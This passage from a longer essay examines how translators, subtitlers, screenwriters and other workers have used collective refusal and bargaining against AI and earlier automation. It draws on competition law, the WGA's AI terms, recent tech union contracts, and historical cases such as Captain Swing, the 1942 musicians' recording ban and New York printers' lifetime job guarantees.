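One reason is that the agency could replace subtitlers who left. If a fifth of them leave, the others can cover the work with machine drafts that make them 25% faster. The agency can also recruit beginners. A screen translator interviewed in ATAA's *Fighting for our Rates* says that people accept poor rates out of enthusiasm, especially early in their careers, hoping for something better later. The translator admits that refusing is easy for someone who works on prestigious films.

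The shortage of subtitlers gave agencies another reason to automate, but it is unclear whether it made them automate sooner, since they already wanted to cut costs and machine translation was improving anyway. Finding out would require data on rates and machine use for many language pairs, to see whether agencies automated fastest where the most subtitlers had left.

### A worldwide workforce and competition law

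An association in one country can organise only some of the people who could do a job. A French subtitler has some protection because the work requires excellent French, but agencies can also look for subtitlers in Belgium, Canada or Morocco. Web developers and designers have less protection, because a restaurant in Chicago can order its website or logo from almost anywhere.

Competition law is another obstacle. Employees may bargain together over pay, but the law generally treats a freelancer as a business, and businesses that agree on minimum prices are normally breaking it. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against self-employed lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to take new cases defending poor clients until the city raised their fees. In 1997 the Federal Trade Commission ordered an international association of conference interpreters to stop fixing fees in the United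 States. American freelancers' position has been less clear since 2022, when an appeals court sided with jockeys who had refused to race in a pay dispute, even though they were independent contractors.

In September 2022, the European Commission relaxed its approach to self-employed people who work alone. Its guidelines let them negotiate collective agreements on pay and conditions if, for example, they earn at least half their income from one client or work through a digital labour platform. The Commission also won't act against agreements they make with a client that has at least ten staff or more than €2 million in annual turnover.

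A group of subtitlers could therefore negotiate post-editing rates with a large agency. But the guidelines don't oblige the agency to negotiate, and they don't protect a price list that translators draw up among themselves. If a translator works directly for 12 small clients, the guidelines may not cover bargaining with any of them.

### What Hollywood's writers won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of US film and television writers, struck for almost five months in 2023. Its members work under a single agreement that covers all the major studios. Actors joined them on strike in July, so the studios had few other ways to make scripted programmes.

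WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the terms that ended the strike. A studio can't require a writer to use AI, though a writer may choose to use it with the studio's consent. The studio must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer. Because the agreement doesn't recognise AI as a writer, a person hired to rewrite an unpublished AI script gets the pay and credit of its first writer, not just a rewrite fee.

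Translators have no such rule, and post-editing at a reduced rate is much like the arrangement the screenwriters ruled out. Under a similar rule, agencies would have had to pay Belgian freelancers €0.09 a word for post-editing from English into French instead of €0.05.

The screenwriters won less control over training. The 2023 agreement doesn't ban studios from using scripts to train AI, and the union only reserved the right to argue that such training breaks the agreement or the law. A new agreement runs from May 2026 to May 2030, and 90% of voting members approved it, according to WGA (2026). It keeps the earlier AI terms and requires studios to notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers, according to the WGA's summary, but it can't veto the licence.

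These terms have not stopped the number of jobs from falling. The WGA counted 3,138 television writing jobs in the 2022–23 season and 1,819 in the next, a fall of 42%. It blames shrinking cable television, a pullback in streaming and the dispute itself, which shortened the season. The number of films the agreement covered hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, but 15% fewer screenwriters had work in the first nine months of 2024 than in the same months of 2022.

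The decline seems to have lasted. In 2025, 27% fewer members of the union's western branch reported any earnings than three years before, according to a Deadline report summarised in WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time*. A contract can make it more expensive to replace writers, but it can't make studios order more series. The fall might have been worse without the AI terms, but there is no similar group of writers without such terms for comparison.

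### Unions for game testers and web engineers

A few unions in the technology industry have also negotiated over AI. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) reached a tentative agreement with Microsoft for 376 testers at the video game company ZeniMax, with six principles for how the company develops and uses AI. Engadget's *ZeniMax and Microsoft ratify union agreement* (2025) reports that the testers approved a full contract with AI protections in June 2025. CWA District 2-13's *Nothing Stops a Blizzard* describes a three-year contract with rules on AI for over 60 testers at another Microsoft studio.

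Web engineers and designers at the New York Times have a union too. The Times Tech Guild's *Let’s build the future of journalism together* says that the union's first contract, from December 2024, includes "just cause", which means the company needs a fair reason to dismiss someone. An engineer dismissed for refusing to use AI could therefore challenge the dismissal, although an arbitrator might well decide that disobeying a reasonable instruction is a fair reason.

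The wording of an AI clause can matter a great deal. The agreement at New York Magazine bans layoffs "due solely" to AI and adds four weeks' severance pay if AI is part of the reason, according to MediaPost's *'New York Magazine' Signs Contract Deal, Prevents A Walkout*. If advertising falls and the magazine decides that AI can cover for ten of its staff, it could argue that AI wasn't the only cause and lay them off with the extra four weeks' severance.

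These contracts cover very few of the people who work in technology and publishing. They are also too new to show what happens when an employer wants to replace the workers they cover with AI agents.

### Threshing machines, records and newspaper type

Enough time has passed to see the results of older disputes. In each one, workers used some form of joint refusal to resist a technology that threatened their jobs.

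| Workers | Who gained | How long it lasted | What happened to the occupation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English farm labourers, 1830 | Hand threshers in the south and east | Roughly 10 to 20 years | Farm labouring survived, but threshing by hand died out |
| US musicians, 1942–44 | Mainly musicians short of work | Decades, through a fund that still pays for concerts | It survived, with far fewer steady jobs playing live |
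| New York newspaper printers, 1974 | About 1,800 printers already in work | Until they retired or left, or their employer went bankrupt | Setting newspaper type disappeared as a trade |

Farm labourers got much of their paid winter work from threshing (separating grain from straw) by hand, and machines took that work away. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking the machines, and the movement spread across southern and eastern England under the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé counted 387 broken threshing machines in their 1969 book *Captain Swing*. Courts had 19 people hanged, sentenced about 500 to transportation to Australia and imprisoned more than 600.

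Hobsbawm and Rudé nevertheless judged this the most successful machine-breaking movement of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years. Many farmers had little reason to replace the broken machines. Labour was cheap, and local taxes paid for poor relief, so a farmer who put labourers out of work helped to support them anyway. Some magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines. But farmers had signed no agreement to do without them, and steam-powered threshing spread in the 1840s and 1850s.

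American musicians had a union, and recording was a better target. Records, jukeboxes and radio were replacing live bands, so from August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians forbade its members to make records. But the record companies had stockpiled new recordings and could reissue old ones or record singers without a band. The government sued the union under competition law and lost, because the courts treated the ban as a labour dispute.

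Decca gave in after about a year. Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944, while Decca was releasing new records. All three agreed to pay a small royalty on each record into a union fund, which hired musicians for free public concerts. In 1947 Congress barred employers from paying into funds run by a union alone, and after another recording ban in 1948 an independent trustee took over the fund.

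The fund compensated musicians for some lost work, but it didn't stop people listening to records. It also divided the profession. Studio musicians in Los Angeles objected that money they might have received as wages was paying for other people's concerts, and formed a rival union in 1958.

In 1974, the union representing New York's newspaper printers let the New York Times and the Daily News bring in computerised typesetting in return for guaranteed lifetime jobs for the papers' regular printers. The Times stopped setting type in hot metal in 1978. Under a guarantee like this, a workforce shrinks only as people leave. If 5% left each year, a workforce of 1,800 printers would fall to about 1,080 after ten years.

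The guarantee did nothing for young people who might have become printers, and it depended on the employer staying solvent. After the Daily News went bankrupt, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the paper could cancel its agreement with the printers. Their national union had already merged into the Communications Workers of America, which now represents the ZeniMax testers.

A similar deal would do little for translators or junior developers. Freelance translators have no employer to guarantee them a job. Software companies have mostly kept their existing developers and hired fewer beginners, which is how the newspapers reduced the number of printers they employed.

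### Where refusal could still buy time

The musicians and printers could stop production that their employers couldn't easily move elsewhere. A newspaper can't sell a missed day's edition later, and a record company without new songs loses sales to one that has them. While they could still do this, the workers got payments or guarantees in writing, and these lasted after the technology had made the workers easier to replace. The farm labourers got no contract, so their gains depended on machines remaining a poor investment.

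In 2012 the Ministry of Justice gave one company the contract to supply court interpreters in England and Wales, and many interpreters refused to register because the pay was lower. The company fell far short of its target for filling bookings, and courts had to delay hearings. The ministry kept the contract but put more money into interpreters' pay the following year. The interpreters had leverage because a trial can't go ahead if the defendant doesn't understand it. But nothing obliged the ministry to negotiate with them, and enough interpreters registered to keep the system going.

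Certified translators could put similar pressure on clients where the law requires a qualified translator. They would probably gain more by bargaining over the fee for checking AI translations than by refusing to check them, because refusal would encourage governments to relax the requirement. Developers who understand a bank's payment system are also hard to replace quickly, but few belong to a union.

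Literary translators have their best chance of slowing the change while publishers still need authors to sign contracts. If an author will sell a novel only with a ban on AI translation, the publisher can't get that novel from anyone else, and the signed contract makes the ban binding. If many bestselling authors insisted on such a ban, publishers would have to keep hiring literary translators for their books, including translators who refuse to use AI. Authors who need the money more might accept AI translation if their books wouldn't otherwise be published abroad.
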